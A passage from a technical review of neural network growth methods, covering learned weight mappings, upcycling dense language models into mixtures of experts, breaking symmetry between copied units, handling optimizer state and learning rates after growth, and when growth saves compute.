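learned numbers, where B₁ and B₂ count the kinds of table in each network (12 in a standard transformer). Growing from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 of width 768 at rank 1 takes 786,648 numbers, about a tenth as many as LiGO's shared matrices.

Pan and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 4, 7 and 10 on small vision transformers. Higher ranks improved the larger network's accuracy after the 100 steps that train the mapping, by up to 1.19 points, but the savings in later training were almost the same, so they used rank 1 in their main experiments. At rank 1, Mango connects every old weight to every new one but has less freedom than LiGO in how it widens each kind of table, so its advantage can't simply come from a more expressive mapping.

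The paper describes the 100 steps as making the child preserve the parent's function, but its objective, like LiGO's, contains only the training loss.

Mango saved more computation than LiGO and bert2BERT in all three of their main experiments: 76.4% on DeiT-B, 39.2% on BERT-Base and 59.9% on a GPT model. But LiGO came behind bert2BERT in all three, which reverses the order that Wang and colleagues had found. Both teams grew DeiT-B from DeiT-S, so their figures for it can be compared directly:

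| Computation saved on DeiT-B | Wang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive stacking | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| bert2BERT | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| LiGO | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| Mango | not tested | 76.4% |

The two results for LiGO are nearly the same, so the disagreement is about how well bert2BERT works. In *LEMON*'s tests on vision transformers, bert2BERT saved nothing. A lead of ten or twenty points over bert2BERT is little evidence that a new method is good, because estimates of that baseline differ so much. *LEMON*'s hand-designed operator saved about 72% for the same change of width, partly because it used a faster learning-rate schedule.

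### LeTs: one small module for many sizes

LiGO learns a new mapping for each pair of parent and child. *Initializing Variable-sized Vision Transformers from Learngene with Learnable Transformation*, by Xia, Zu and colleagues, introduces LeTs, which learns one mapping that can produce children of many sizes. LeTs trains a compact module of 8 layers and 15 million parameters together with the matrices that expand it, instead of starting from a finished parent.

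During this training, the module and its matrices form a network with 16 layers and twice the width. This network trains for 300 passes over ImageNet and also learns from the outputs of a larger, already trained network. To make a child of a given size, the developer expands the module using some rows of the learned matrices, usually the first ones. The expansion keeps the module's own weights and adds learned combinations of them alongside, whereas LiGO can replace every weight with a blend. The expansion also blends layers only within small groups.

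A child with 12 layers and 86.6 million parameters scored 80.1% on ImageNet with no further training, compared with 79.6% for the same network trained from scratch for 100 passes. After brief tuning, the child reached 80.8%. When Xia and colleagues used LiGO's way of expanding the module instead, it reached 79.1%, and when they left out the larger network's outputs, 78.4%. Distillation contributed more than the new form of the mapping. Because of distillation, the children inherit from both the module's weights and the larger network's outputs, so LeTs is poor evidence of what a network inherits from weights alone.

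### GradMax: new units that learn quickly

*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) leaves the old weights unchanged and chooses only the weights of the new units. It sets the new units' incoming weights to zero, so they output zero and the network's function doesn't change. This is true whatever the outgoing weights are, so GradMax picks the ones that give the incoming weights the largest gradient on the next step.

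Let h be the outputs of the layer below the new unit and δ the error signal at the layer above. Averaging the products of their entries over a batch gives the matrix G = E[δhᵀ]. If w holds the new unit's outgoing weights, the gradient for its incoming weights is wᵀG. Suppose G has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and w must have length 1. Then w = (0, 1) gives a gradient of length 1, an equal mixture of both directions gives 2.24, and w = (1, 0) gives the maximum, 3. For any G, the singular value decomposition finds the w of length 1 that gives the largest gradient. To add k units, GradMax uses the k strongest directions, one per unit.

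The method requires an activation function that outputs zero at zero but has a nonzero slope there, because otherwise no error signal gets through. Software normally treats ReLU's slope at zero as 0, so Evci and colleagues changed it to 1.

Evci and colleagues tested GradMax on image classifiers that began at a quarter of their final width and grew during training. On ImageNet, the network grown with GradMax reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for one whose new units got random weights and 70.8% for one that had its full width from the start. All three trained for the same number of steps, so the two grown networks used less computation. They did not test transformers.

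A network grown with GradMax starts with exactly its parent's function, and its new units are initialized so that training changes that function as fast as possible. LiGO, by contrast, changes the function before ordinary training begins.

### What a learned mapping needs, and later comparisons

Learning the mapping requires suitable training data as well as the parent's weights, and the makers of open models often don't release that data. It also requires enough memory to run the child while training M, though little computation. The parent and child must have the same design. They must also use the same vocabulary, because LiGO widens the vocabulary table but has no rule for adding or changing tokens. For each new kind of component, the developer has to decide which matrix widens it.

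The mapping can also be hard to train. In *CLIP-Map*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same factored form to shrink CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Training went badly when the two width matrices started from ordinary random numbers. Each coefficient is a product of two entries, so if the entries have a variance of 0.01, the coefficients have a variance of only 0.0001, and the resulting weights are on the wrong scale. Zhang and colleagues instead started training from diagonal matrices, which copy part of the original weights.

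*Stacking Your Transformers* gives the strongest reason to doubt that learning the mapping is worthwhile. In its comparison, a learned mapping was slightly slower than plain copying for adding layers and much slower for adding width. The deeper network also averaged 51.5% on benchmarks with the learned mapping, against 52.8% with stacking. Du and colleagues wrote their own implementation of LiGO, so differences in the details may explain some of the shortfall. Still, the models were about three times the size of GPT2-Medium, on which LiGO had already shown its smallest saving.

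Mallik and colleagues say that few developers use growth methods partly because the methods must be adapted to each architecture. Their own method, which shrinks the weights and adds noise, applies the same rule to every table of weights and has no mapping to learn. They compared it with hand-designed operators but not with LiGO, so it is still unknown whether it works better than LiGO.

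## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Most of the growth operators described so far change a model's size but not its architecture. Upcycling changes the architecture by turning a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *OLMoE* (2024) lists MiniCPM, Qwen2 and, reportedly, Mixtral among the models made this way.

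In a mixture-of-experts model, several feed-forward layers, called experts, take the place of the single feed-forward layer in a transformer block. A small table of weights, the router, turns each token's vector x into one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

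where the sum runs over those k experts. The number of stored parameters grows with the number of experts, but the computation per token depends only on how many are active. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which stores 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token.

### Copying the whole layer

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). They kept the parent's attention, normalization and vocabulary tables, and replaced every other feed-forward layer with 32 experts, each a copy of that layer. Only the router started from random numbers. This enlarged a small T5 language model from 248 million parameters to 2 billion.

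The conversion is function-preserving even with a random router, provided the weights on the active experts sum to one. All the experts compute the same function F at first, so the output is F(x) times the sum of the weights, whichever experts the router picks. If it picks three with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the layer outputs 0.6·F(x). Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.6, gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so the layer outputs F(x).

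In practice, the converted model often does not fully match the original. Komatsuzaki and colleagues let each expert in some layers choose which tokens to process, so a token that no expert chose got no feed-forward output. They also left the weights undivided in their language models, so these models lost quality at conversion. Dividing the weights barely affected later pretraining accuracy (70.7% against 70.8%) and lowered the average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 79.3 to 78.8.

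The upcycled models recovered quickly. Komatsuzaki and colleagues trained the smallest T5 child with extra computation equal to about 60% of the parent's training, and it scored 79.2 on SuperGLUE. The parent scored 77.1 when trained further for as long, and a mixture of experts trained from scratch with the same extra computation scored 74.5. The model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the parent's training computation to catch up in pretraining accuracy.

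### Cutting the layer into slices

Many newer models use dozens or hundreds of small experts instead of a few large ones. To make them from a dense model, a developer cuts each feed-forward layer into slices and copies the slices. Each inner unit contributes separately to the layer's output, so the layer is exactly the sum of its slices. With two slices A and B,

F(x) = A(x) + B(x).

Suppose the child has two copies of each slice, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, with two experts active per token. If a random router picks A₁ and A₂, the layer computes A(x) twice and omits B(x). Two of the six possible pairs repeat one slice and omit the other in this way. With eight slices, eight copies of each and eight active experts, a random choice includes every slice only about 0.4% of the time. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a child made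 this way started with a very high loss and never got back to its parent's loss.

Their fix, which NVIDIA also describes as part of its Megatron Core training software, gives A₁ and B₁ one shared set of random router weights and A₂ and B₂ another. A₁ and B₁ then get equal scores for any token, as do A₂ and B₂, so the two highest scores always belong to a complete pair.

The output is still too small. Let G be the number of slices, E the number of copies of each, and T the number of active experts. There are E·G experts, and with a fresh router each has a probability of about 1/(E·G). The active experts add up to T/G complete layers, so the child's layer outputs about

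T/(E·G²) · F(x).

This is a quarter of F(x) in the small example and 1/64 in the case with 64 experts. He and colleagues compensate by enlarging the weights. Their main parent squares the output of its ReLU, so multiplying both of the layer's weight tables by s multiplies the layer's output by s³, with s² coming from the first table and s from the second. The right value of s is therefore the cube root of E·G²/T, which is 4 for the 64 experts. Of the three values they tried on a smaller model, 4 worked best.

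This brings the child close to its parent but doesn't make the operator function-preserving, because the probabilities are only roughly equal. In He and colleagues' worked example, they are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The active pair outputs 0.3·F(x), and multiplying that by four gives 1.2·F(x). NVIDIA's claim that the child's output is the same as the dense model's is therefore too strong.

An exact version exists when the number of active experts, T, equals the number of slices. Because the active experts' scores are tied, applying softmax only to those scores gives each expert a weight of 1/T, and multiplying the second weight table by T restores F(x). But He and colleagues found that training went better when softmax covered all the scores and when both tables shared the scaling.

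They then tested upcycling on Nemotron-4 15B, which scored 59.3% on the knowledge test MMLU. Another trillion tokens of ordinary training raised its score to 65.3%. An upcycled model with 64 small experts, which used the same computation per token, reached 66.2% on the same data. An upcycled model with eight full-sized experts, two of them active, reached 67.6% but used more computation. Most of either upcycled model's improvement over the original model would therefore have come without upcycling.

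In *Marco-MoE* (2026), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba set up the router differently. They started from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters. For Marco-Mini, the larger of their two models, they cut each feed-forward layer into 4 slices and expanded these into 256 experts, 8 of which are active for each token. The resulting model has 17.3 billion parameters and uses 0.86 billion per token. They multiplied the weights by the cube root of the number of slices, but set all the router's weights to zero instead of tying them in groups. All the experts then have equal scores, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which eight process a token. The method doesn't guarantee that these eight cover all four slices.

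### Why identical experts specialize slowly

A mixture of experts is worth its extra memory only if the experts learn to do different things, but exact copies all produce the same output for a given token. When the active experts' weights sum to one, changing the router's scores therefore doesn't change the combined output, so at first the router gets no gradient from the prediction loss. Developers usually add a second loss that encourages even use of the experts, and this loss does give the router a gradient. The copies become different only because the router happens to send them different tokens.

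*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up by randomizing part of each copy. For each expert, it picks half of the inner units at random and replaces all their weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. The halves are picked separately, so when two experts are active, about a quarter of the parent's units survive in both. Because some weights are replaced, the child no longer computes the same function as its parent.

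They compared several starting points for a mixture of eight experts, most of them using a 1.5-billion-parameter parent. The scores are averages over 12 tasks in English and Japanese, after 500 billion tokens of training:

| How the experts started | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random, along with the rest of the network | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 37.4 |
| Random, with the rest of the network from the parent | 38.9 |
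| Copies with noise added to half of the weights | 39.1 |
| Copies with half of the units replaced | 40.3 |

The parent scored 32.5. The child in the third row took nothing from its parent's feed-forward layers, yet it beat the child that had exact copies of them, so much of the benefit of upcycling must come from the attention layers and vocabulary tables. Komatsuzaki and colleagues had found the opposite in image models, where random experts took a long time to catch up with copied ones.

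Under one common load-balancing rule, the router in the child with exact copies sent almost all tokens to two experts in each layer. A stricter rule spread the load but did not lower the loss, so the uneven use probably resulted from the experts' similarity rather than causing the slow learning. In the child with replaced units, some experts mainly processed Japanese, while others mainly processed English or program code.

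At a larger size, Nakamura and colleagues turned a 3.7-billion-parameter parent into a child with 18 billion parameters, 5.9 billion of them active. The child scored 44.4, about the same as a dense model with 13 billion parameters (44.5), and they estimate that training it took a quarter of the dense model's computation. Including the parent's training raises that to about 63%. The conversion still saved computation, because the parent reached only 41.1 when they trained it further, even though its total training used more computation than the original parent's and the child's combined.

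He and colleagues, however, saw no improvement when they randomly reset half of the expert weights in a 2-billion-parameter model. This may be partly because they trained for only 110 billion tokens, although Nakamura and colleagues saw an advantage within 150 billion. A high learning rate may also have some of the same effect as resetting weights. When He and colleagues returned the learning rate to its early level, the cosine similarity between the experts and the parent's layers fell from almost 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the child reached a lower loss.

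Jiang and colleagues combined slicing with the replacement of units and trained Marco-Mini on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages. They compared it with a dense model from the same family as its parent:

| | Marco-Mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 0.86 billion | 4 billion |
| Training computation (10²³ operations) | 1.56 | 8.64 |
| English benchmarks | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| General multilingual benchmarks | 50.9 | 48.3 |
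| Cultural and regional benchmarks | 65.0 | 65.6 |

The computation figure for Marco-Mini appears to include its parent's training. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Marco-Mini's own training took only about 0.26 × 10²³ operations. In a shorter trial of 100 billion tokens, the upcycled model learned much faster than one started from random weights, and enlarging the weights reduced sudden jumps in the loss without changing the final loss. Jiang and colleagues did not compare replaced units with intact slices, so their results can't settle the disagreement about replacement.

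The experts specialized, even though they were all made from the same few slices of each layer in a much smaller model. The router used similar sets of experts for Spanish, French, Portuguese and Italian, and rather different ones for Thai, Arabic and Hebrew.

However, Marco-Mini would be a poor subject for studying inherited dispositions, because Jiang and colleagues trained the chat version to match the outputs of two larger Qwen models. If the chat version answers like a Qwen model, the resemblance could have come from those outputs or from its parent's weights.

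### LightningLM: one lineage, three kinds of growth

LightningLM, the family of models that Shravan grew, went through a conversion to experts, an increase in depth and an increase in the number of experts:

| Stage | Layers | Experts chosen by the router | Parameters used per token | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense seed | 8 | None | 1.78 billion | 1.78 billion |
| First mixture | 8 | 2 of 20 | 2.24 billion | 4.96 billion |
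| Deeper mixture | 20 | 2 of 20 | 3.92 billion | 9.36 billion |
| Final model | 20 | 12 of 460 | 5.93 billion | 118.67 billion |

Shravan reports the loss on held-out text in each domain but no benchmark scores. The results show that such growth is feasible on one eight-GPU machine, but without a network of the final size trained from scratch for comparison, we can't tell how much the final model gained from the smaller ones it grew from.

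In the first step, the seed's whole feed-forward layer became a shared expert that processes every token, and each of the 20 other experts received a random half of the layer's units. The shared expert alone would have reproduced the seed's layer, but the other experts' outputs were added to its own, which raised the loss from about 2.9 to between 5.0 and 5.8. Setting those experts' output matrices to zero, as LLaMA Pro does in its new blocks, would have avoided the rise.

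To go from 8 layers to 20, Shravan used layers 1–8, then 1–4, then 1–8 again. The order 1–8, 1–8, 1–4 gave a slightly lower loss in a short trial (3.66 against 3.74), but Shravan rejected it because the table that produces the next-token scores had been trained only on the output of layer 8. This argument is reasonable, but it was not tested in a longer run.

For the final step, Shravan made 23 copies of each expert and replaced half of the units in every copy. The expert weights were then kept fixed in compressed form, and training changed the experts only through small correction matrices, as in LoRA. Each expert in the final model is therefore its starting weights plus a limited correction, which keeps it closer to the previous model than ordinary training would.

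Some of the mistakes were obvious from the loss, while others left it looking normal. One attempt to make the initial experts as different as possible began with a loss near 12, about what a model would get by giving equal probability to all 131,072 tokens.

The worst of these was a loading error. An early conversion to the final size saved the weights under the smaller model's names, but the larger model used different names for some parts. The loading software skipped the names that didn't match, left those parts with random weights and reported success. The file size and parameter count were correct, and training began at a loss of 2.95. Shravan saw that the loss should have been about 2.55 only after fixing the error. The corrected converter goes through the larger model's list of names and stops if it has no weights for one.

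The same error could mislead anyone studying inheritance, since a child model may lack one of its parent's behaviors only because the weights that produce it failed to load. With a function-preserving operator, comparing the outputs of parent and child before training reveals the error immediately. LightningLM's operators change the function even when the weights load correctly, so the only sign of the error was a somewhat high loss.

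The second failure occurred in a trial where the 23 copies of each expert were nearly identical. Early in training, the router settled on one copy of each expert, and the others received too little training to become different. Within a few hundred steps, the number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168 of the 460, while the model still had the parameter count of a much larger network. Choosing experts partly at random during early training kept all of them in use. These counts come from session notes, not saved logs, but the logs of the released model, whose copies had half their units replaced, also show tokens concentrating on a few experts early in training.

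## Training the grown network: identical copies and optimizer state

Copies of an expert can diverge because the router sends them different tokens. Duplicated units in an ordinary layer have no router, so every copy processes every token, and plain gradient descent never makes them diverge.

### Why identical copies stay identical

The network that Net2WiderNet produced in the earlier example has three hidden ReLU units with incoming weights (1, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 1), and outgoing weights 3, 2 and 2. On the input (2, 1), the units compute 1, 5 and 5, and the output is 23.

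Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for an outgoing weight is δ times what its unit computes. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is δ times the unit's outgoing weight times the input.

| Unit | Gradient for the outgoing weight | Gradient for the incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | δ | (6δ, 3δ) |
| Second | 5δ | (4δ, 2δ) |
| Third, a copy of the second | 5δ | (4δ, 2δ) |

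The loss affects these gradients only through δ, which is the same for all three units, so the second and third units get equal gradients under any loss. If the correct answer is 20 and the loss is half the squared error, δ = 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, both copies move to incoming weights (1.88, 0.94) and an outgoing weight of 1.85. They are still identical, so by the same argument they remain identical after every later step.

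Together the copies act as one unit with an outgoing weight of 3.70. The three-unit network can therefore compute only what a two-unit network could, although running it takes more operations.

Yu and colleagues call this a "symmetry lock" and show that it also holds for AdamW, a common optimizer, and Muon, a newer one. Muon adjusts each table's update so that the update's directions have similar strength, but this adjustment treats identical columns identically, so it doesn't separate them.

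In practice, identical copies seem to diverge during training. Samragh and colleagues added no noise to their main models, yet the cosine similarity between duplicated weights fell from 1 in most layers. They suggest that random operations such as dropout caused this. Yu and colleagues' network grown with plain copies also ended with a lower loss (2.3276) than the smaller network trained for the whole run (2.3673), which would be surprising if the copies had stayed identical. But plain copies did worse than new units that started from random numbers or zeros, so the copies probably diverged slowly or incompletely.

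### Ways to separate the copies

For a layer with an arbitrary activation function, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) lists only two ways to add units without changing the function the network computes: copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weights, or adding units whose outgoing weights cancel. Any other change to the copies alters that function at least slightly.

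Adding noise is the simplest such change. If the third unit's incoming weights become (2.1, 0.9), it computes 5.1 instead of 5, and the output rises from 23 to 23.2. The two copies now get different gradients. Mallik and colleagues kept this noise small in their Net2Net comparison so the child would still start close to its parent.

Noise that cancels, as in HyperCloning, avoids the initial error, but it made little difference in Yu and colleagues' experiments either.

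Dropout makes exact copies diverge during training without altering their starting weights, and Chen and colleagues accepted it as an alternative to adding noise. On a step where dropout switches off the third unit but not the second, only the second learns. But many developers now pretrain language models without dropout and would have to add it for this purpose.

Splitting the outgoing weights unevenly, as in *LEMON*, makes noise unnecessary. If the copies have outgoing weights of 3 and 1, the gradients for their incoming weights are (6δ, 3δ) and (2δ, δ), so plain gradient descent separates the copies on the first step. How well this works with other optimizers depends on how they use the gradient's size.

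### The optimizer's running averages

Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps two running averages for every weight. With gradient g and learning rate λ, the weight θ changes as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − λm/(√v + ε)

The first moment, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, v, averages their squares. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also uses a step counter to correct both averages for starting at zero.

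Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that Adam's division by √v cancels any constant factor in the gradients. This makes uneven splitting less effective at separating the copies. If the outgoing weights are 3 and 1, one copy's incoming gradient is three times the other's, but Adam at first changes both copies' incoming weights by the same amount. The incoming weights separate only because the outgoing weights change too. Equal steps might take the outgoing weights to 2.9 and 0.9, raising their ratio from 3 to 3.2. If the layer has several outputs, a developer can avoid this problem by splitting each outgoing weight in a different proportion, so that the copies' gradients differ in direction as well as size.

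Resetting the averages to zero can disturb the weights that came from the parent. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1 and so contains no useful signal. With β₁ = 0.9, m stays near ±0.05 while √v is about 1, so each step moves the weight by only 5% of the learning rate. On the first step after a reset, the bias-corrected averages contain only one gradient, so the weight moves by the full learning rate, about nineteen times as far. A developer who resets the averages must also reset the step counter, because with the common setting β₂ = 0.999, an old counter would make the first step more than three times the learning rate.

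Copying the averages avoids this, but the copies may have the wrong scale. The duplicated unit's outgoing weight was 4 in the parent and is 2 in each copy, so its incoming gradients are half as large. The matching m is therefore half the old one, and v is a quarter. Shen and colleagues rescale the averages by 0.5 or 0.25 where the operator requires it, and set them to zero in new identity layers. In their first experiments, they did not grow the averages with the weights. The optimizer took many steps to re-estimate them, and training could be unstable in the meantime.

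Yu and colleagues found no benefit from the rescaling, probably because skipping it causes only a brief error in step size. If m and √v are both twice as large as they should be, their ratio is still correct. New gradients then correct m faster than v, which makes the steps too small until v catches up. With β₂ = 0.95, as in their runs, about 95% of the old v is gone after 60 steps.

Adam can train two networks differently even when they compute the same function. Kim's simplest example is f = ab, which equals 1 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If one Adam step lowers every weight by 0.01, the product falls to 0.980 in the first case and 0.899 in the second. Query and key tables can be rescaled in the same way, since doubling one and halving the other leaves attention unchanged. Kim rescaled such pairs in a saved language model with 123.8 million parameters and resumed training. The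 validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling. Periodically rebalancing the pairs brought the perplexity back to within 0.02 of the unaltered model's. These experiments didn't involve growth, but a growth operator also changes the relative scale of the two tables when it puts a correction factor in the key table and not the query table.

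### The learning rate after growth

Developers usually raise the learning rate over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. By the end of training, the parent's weights have reached values where large steps can increase the loss. For example, if a single weight w has loss 5(w − 1)² and is currently 1.1, a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 1.09, closer to the best value of 1. A learning rate of 0.25 moves it to 0.85, and its distance from 1 grows by half with each step.

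A sudden high learning rate can therefore damage what the growth operator preserved, as in the *LEMON* runs where accuracy fell as soon as training resumed. Dispositions that don't appear in the new data may not come back, even if the average loss recovers.

Developers disagree about whether to restart the schedule. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes growing a language model from 3 layers to 6 and then 9, resetting Adam's averages and repeating the warm-up each time so that averages from the shallower network don't bias the deeper one. *Growing to See* (2026), on vision transformers, instead gives each inserted layer copies of its source layer's averages and step counter, and continues the overall schedule without a break.

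*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) also keeps one schedule throughout. For a 12-layer GPT-2, it reports the best results with a version of Muon and a schedule that holds the learning rate steady for most of training, then lowers it near the end. This held whether the network was grown 30%, 50% or 70% of the way through training. A steady learning rate may help because the steps haven't yet become small when the new layers are added.

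| Method | Adam's averages at growth | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Grown and rescaled with the weights | Moves to the point in the larger network's schedule with the same loss |
| *Growing to See* | Copied | Continues |
| *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* | Reset | Restarts with a warm-up |
| SPARKLING | Kept for old weights, zero for new ones | Continues for old weights, rises briefly for new ones |

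### SPARKLING: widening halfway through training

Growing a network early in training saves little compute, because the small network has processed only a small share of the tokens by then. Yu and colleagues therefore waited until halfway through their 200-billion-token run to grow their network. It started as a mixture of experts with 2.56 billion parameters, 450 million of them active for each token.

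Widening is risky at this stage because the network's parts have already adapted to the strength of one another's signals. If a developer duplicates all of an expert's inner units without halving their outgoing weights, the expert's output doubles. If the new units are random instead, they add noise about as strong as the original signal. The loss can jump in either case.

SPARKLING keeps the ratio between the RMS of a layer's output and that of its input unchanged. Adding output units of the usual size doesn't alter this ratio, but adding inputs does, because each output is a sum over the inputs. If the number of inputs doubles and the new terms are independent of the old ones, the variance of the sum doubles, so all the weights have to be divided by √2. If the new terms are exact copies, the sum itself doubles, so the weights have to be halved, as in Net2WiderNet.

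The rule preserves the function when copying exactly doubles the width, but not when the width grows from 512 to 768. In that case it multiplies every weight by 1/√2.5, or about 0.63, whereas Net2WiderNet halves only the duplicated ones. Yu and colleagues also shrink the old weights when the new ones start at zero, even though this changes a function that the zeros would have preserved. They justify this by pointing out that the zeros become nonzero within a few steps. The size of the resulting jump in the loss did not predict the final loss.

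SPARKLING then breaks the symmetry by keeping the optimizer's running averages for the original weights and starting those for the copies at zero. The originals and copies therefore take different steps even when their gradients are equal, and once the weights differ, their gradients do too. Copying all the averages or resetting all of them treats both halves alike, and led to slower recovery and a higher final loss.

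The copies' learning rate also rises to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps and then declines, while the original weights stay on the old schedule. The loss rises after growth but soon recovers.

The final losses after doubling the experts' inner width compare as follows:

| Treatment | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Smaller network, not grown | 2.3673 |
| Plain copies | 2.3276 |
| Copies with cancelling noise | 2.3256 |
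| Uneven splitting, random proportions | 2.3234 |
| Higher learning rate for all weights | 2.3193 |
| Uneven splitting, 1 to 2 | 2.3180 |
| SPARKLING | 2.3153 |
| Larger network from scratch | 2.3096 |

Uneven splitting in the ratio 1 to 2 achieved most of SPARKLING's improvement over plain copies, even though Adam tends to cancel the difference. The comparison also favours SPARKLING somewhat, because Yu and colleagues chose the size and length of its learning-rate boost in this same setting. Copying was hardly essential, since new units whose incoming weights started at zero reached 2.3154 with the other parts of the method in place.

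Yu and colleagues also doubled the width of the residual stream, alone and together with the experts' inner width:

| What doubled | Computation saved | Loss: scratch / SPARKLING | Benchmark average: scratch / SPARKLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' inner width | 20% | 2.3096 / 2.3153 | 59.64 / 60.30 |
| Residual stream | 25% | 2.2795 / 2.2933 | 60.46 / 61.13 |
| Both | 35% | 2.2225 / 2.2415 | 60.89 / 62.55 |

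The 35% saving follows from the sizes. The network used 0.45 billion parameters per token for the first half of training and 1.5 billion for the second, an average of 0.975 billion. Training from scratch would have used 1.5 billion throughout. The run took 140 hours instead of 209.

The grown networks had slightly higher losses than those trained from scratch but better benchmark averages. Yu and colleagues suggest that growth leads to solutions that generalize better. But one arithmetic test accounts for more than half of the gain in all three cases. When both widths doubled, for example, the score on that test rose from 55 to 66.

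### UpLoop: copied layers with copied averages

In UpLoop, Liang and colleagues copy both the weights and Adam's averages for every duplicated layer, and they set the learning rate by the total number of tokens without restarting the schedule. Copying both for duplicated units within a layer would keep those units identical. Duplicated layers diverge because they are at different depths: the upper copy's input already includes the lower copy's output, so the two get different gradients from the first step.

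In the 370-million-parameter model, layers copied from the same source in the last growth step changed a great deal during training but were still recognizably related at the end. Their average cosine similarity fell from 1 to 0.383, compared with 0.024 for other pairs of layers at the end of training.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether layers descended from the same original layer functioned similarly. They replaced one layer's attention output with what another layer would have produced from the same input, scaled to the same size. This raised the loss by 0.029 when both layers had the same origin and by 0.099 when they didn't. For feed-forward outputs, the increases were 0.055 and 0.098. Depth growth can therefore copy the whole training state and still allow the new layers to learn something different.

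### Staying with the parent or using the extra width

A developer can make the symmetry lock within a layer complete by adjusting the copies' learning rates. In the three-unit example, the copies' combined outgoing weight fell to 3.70 after one step, while the parent's single weight of 4 would have fallen to 3.85. Halving the learning rate for the copies' outgoing weights and doubling it for their incoming weights removes this difference, so the child still computes the same function as the parent after the step.

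Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *μpscaling Small Models* that if a developer widens a network by a whole-number multiple and rescales the optimizer's averages and settings along with the weights, the larger network matches, throughout training, what the original would have become with the same further training. The result covers plain gradient descent, Adam and AdamW, and most standard architectures, including transformers.

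Training a child network whose copies stay identical is equivalent to continuing to train the parent, but takes more compute. Ma and colleagues therefore add noise and choose the amount by experiment. Because adding no noise is equivalent to not growing the network, including zero in the search also tests whether growth is worthwhile. In all their experiments, on a small classifier, an image network and GPT-2, the search selected a nonzero amount. The noise raised the starting loss above the parent's final loss, but the loss fell sharply within a few steps. The wider networks reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, although the image network did worse on unseen images.

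Searching for the right noise and learning rate at full size takes a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues instead searched on a small GPT-2, widening its attention heads from 16 to 32 dimensions, then used the settings they chose to widen the heads of a larger GPT-2 from 160 to 320. Each trial on the small model took about 1/48 of the computation of a full-size trial.

Without noise, a developer could predict all of the child's later behaviour by training the smaller parent on the same data. Adding noise so that the child can use its extra width means this prediction is no longer guaranteed to be right.

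## When growing beats starting from scratch

A grown network usually learns faster at first than a randomly initialized one because it starts with trained weights. Whether growing saves compute overall depends on how long both networks train, how much larger the grown network is than the original, and whether the comparison includes the original's training.

### What to count

Networks of different sizes use different amounts of computation per token, so comparing their training by steps or tokens can be misleading. The usual measure is total computation.

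Ma and colleagues give their results both with and without the parent's training. The table shows how many times more computation a network trained from scratch used than the grown one, when the grown one stopped at the other's lowest training loss:

| Network | Parent's training left out | Parent's training included |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, plain gradient descent | 18.9 | 8.5 |
| Small classifier, AdamW | 3.7 | 3.0 |
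| Image network | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Ma and colleagues point out that a parent network is often useful in its own right and that a developer can grow it more than once, which spreads the compute used to train it over several uses. A developer who trains a parent only to grow it has to count all of that compute when comparing growing with starting from scratch.

A grown network may learn faster at first, but a network trained from scratch can catch up later. OpenAI's engineers repeatedly enlarged and modified OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, but a version they later retrained from scratch ended up stronger. Loss also drops quickly when a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, so the two networks can be compared fairly only after both have finished their learning-rate schedules.

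### Shrink-zero-perturb

Mallik and colleagues compared growth with training from scratch on GPT-2-style models of seven sizes, from 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. All the models have eight layers, and the larger ones are wider, with more attention heads of the same size. Each run used 10, 20 or 30 tokens of text per parameter. Under the widely used Chinchilla rule, about 20 tokens per parameter is best for a fixed amount of computation.

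Their growth operator, shrink-zero-perturb, treats every table of weights alike:

child's weights = 0.4 × (parent's weights, padded with zeros) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the width, or about 0.06 in a child of width 256. In that child, an inherited weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus noise, and a new weight is noise alone. The rule needs only the weights from the parent. It adapts shrink-and-perturb, an older method that helps a trained network of unchanged size learn from new data.

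This child doesn't compute the same function as its parent. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so shrinking both sets of weights to 40% reduces the scores to 16% or less, ignoring the noise. Each head then spreads its attention much more evenly than in the parent.

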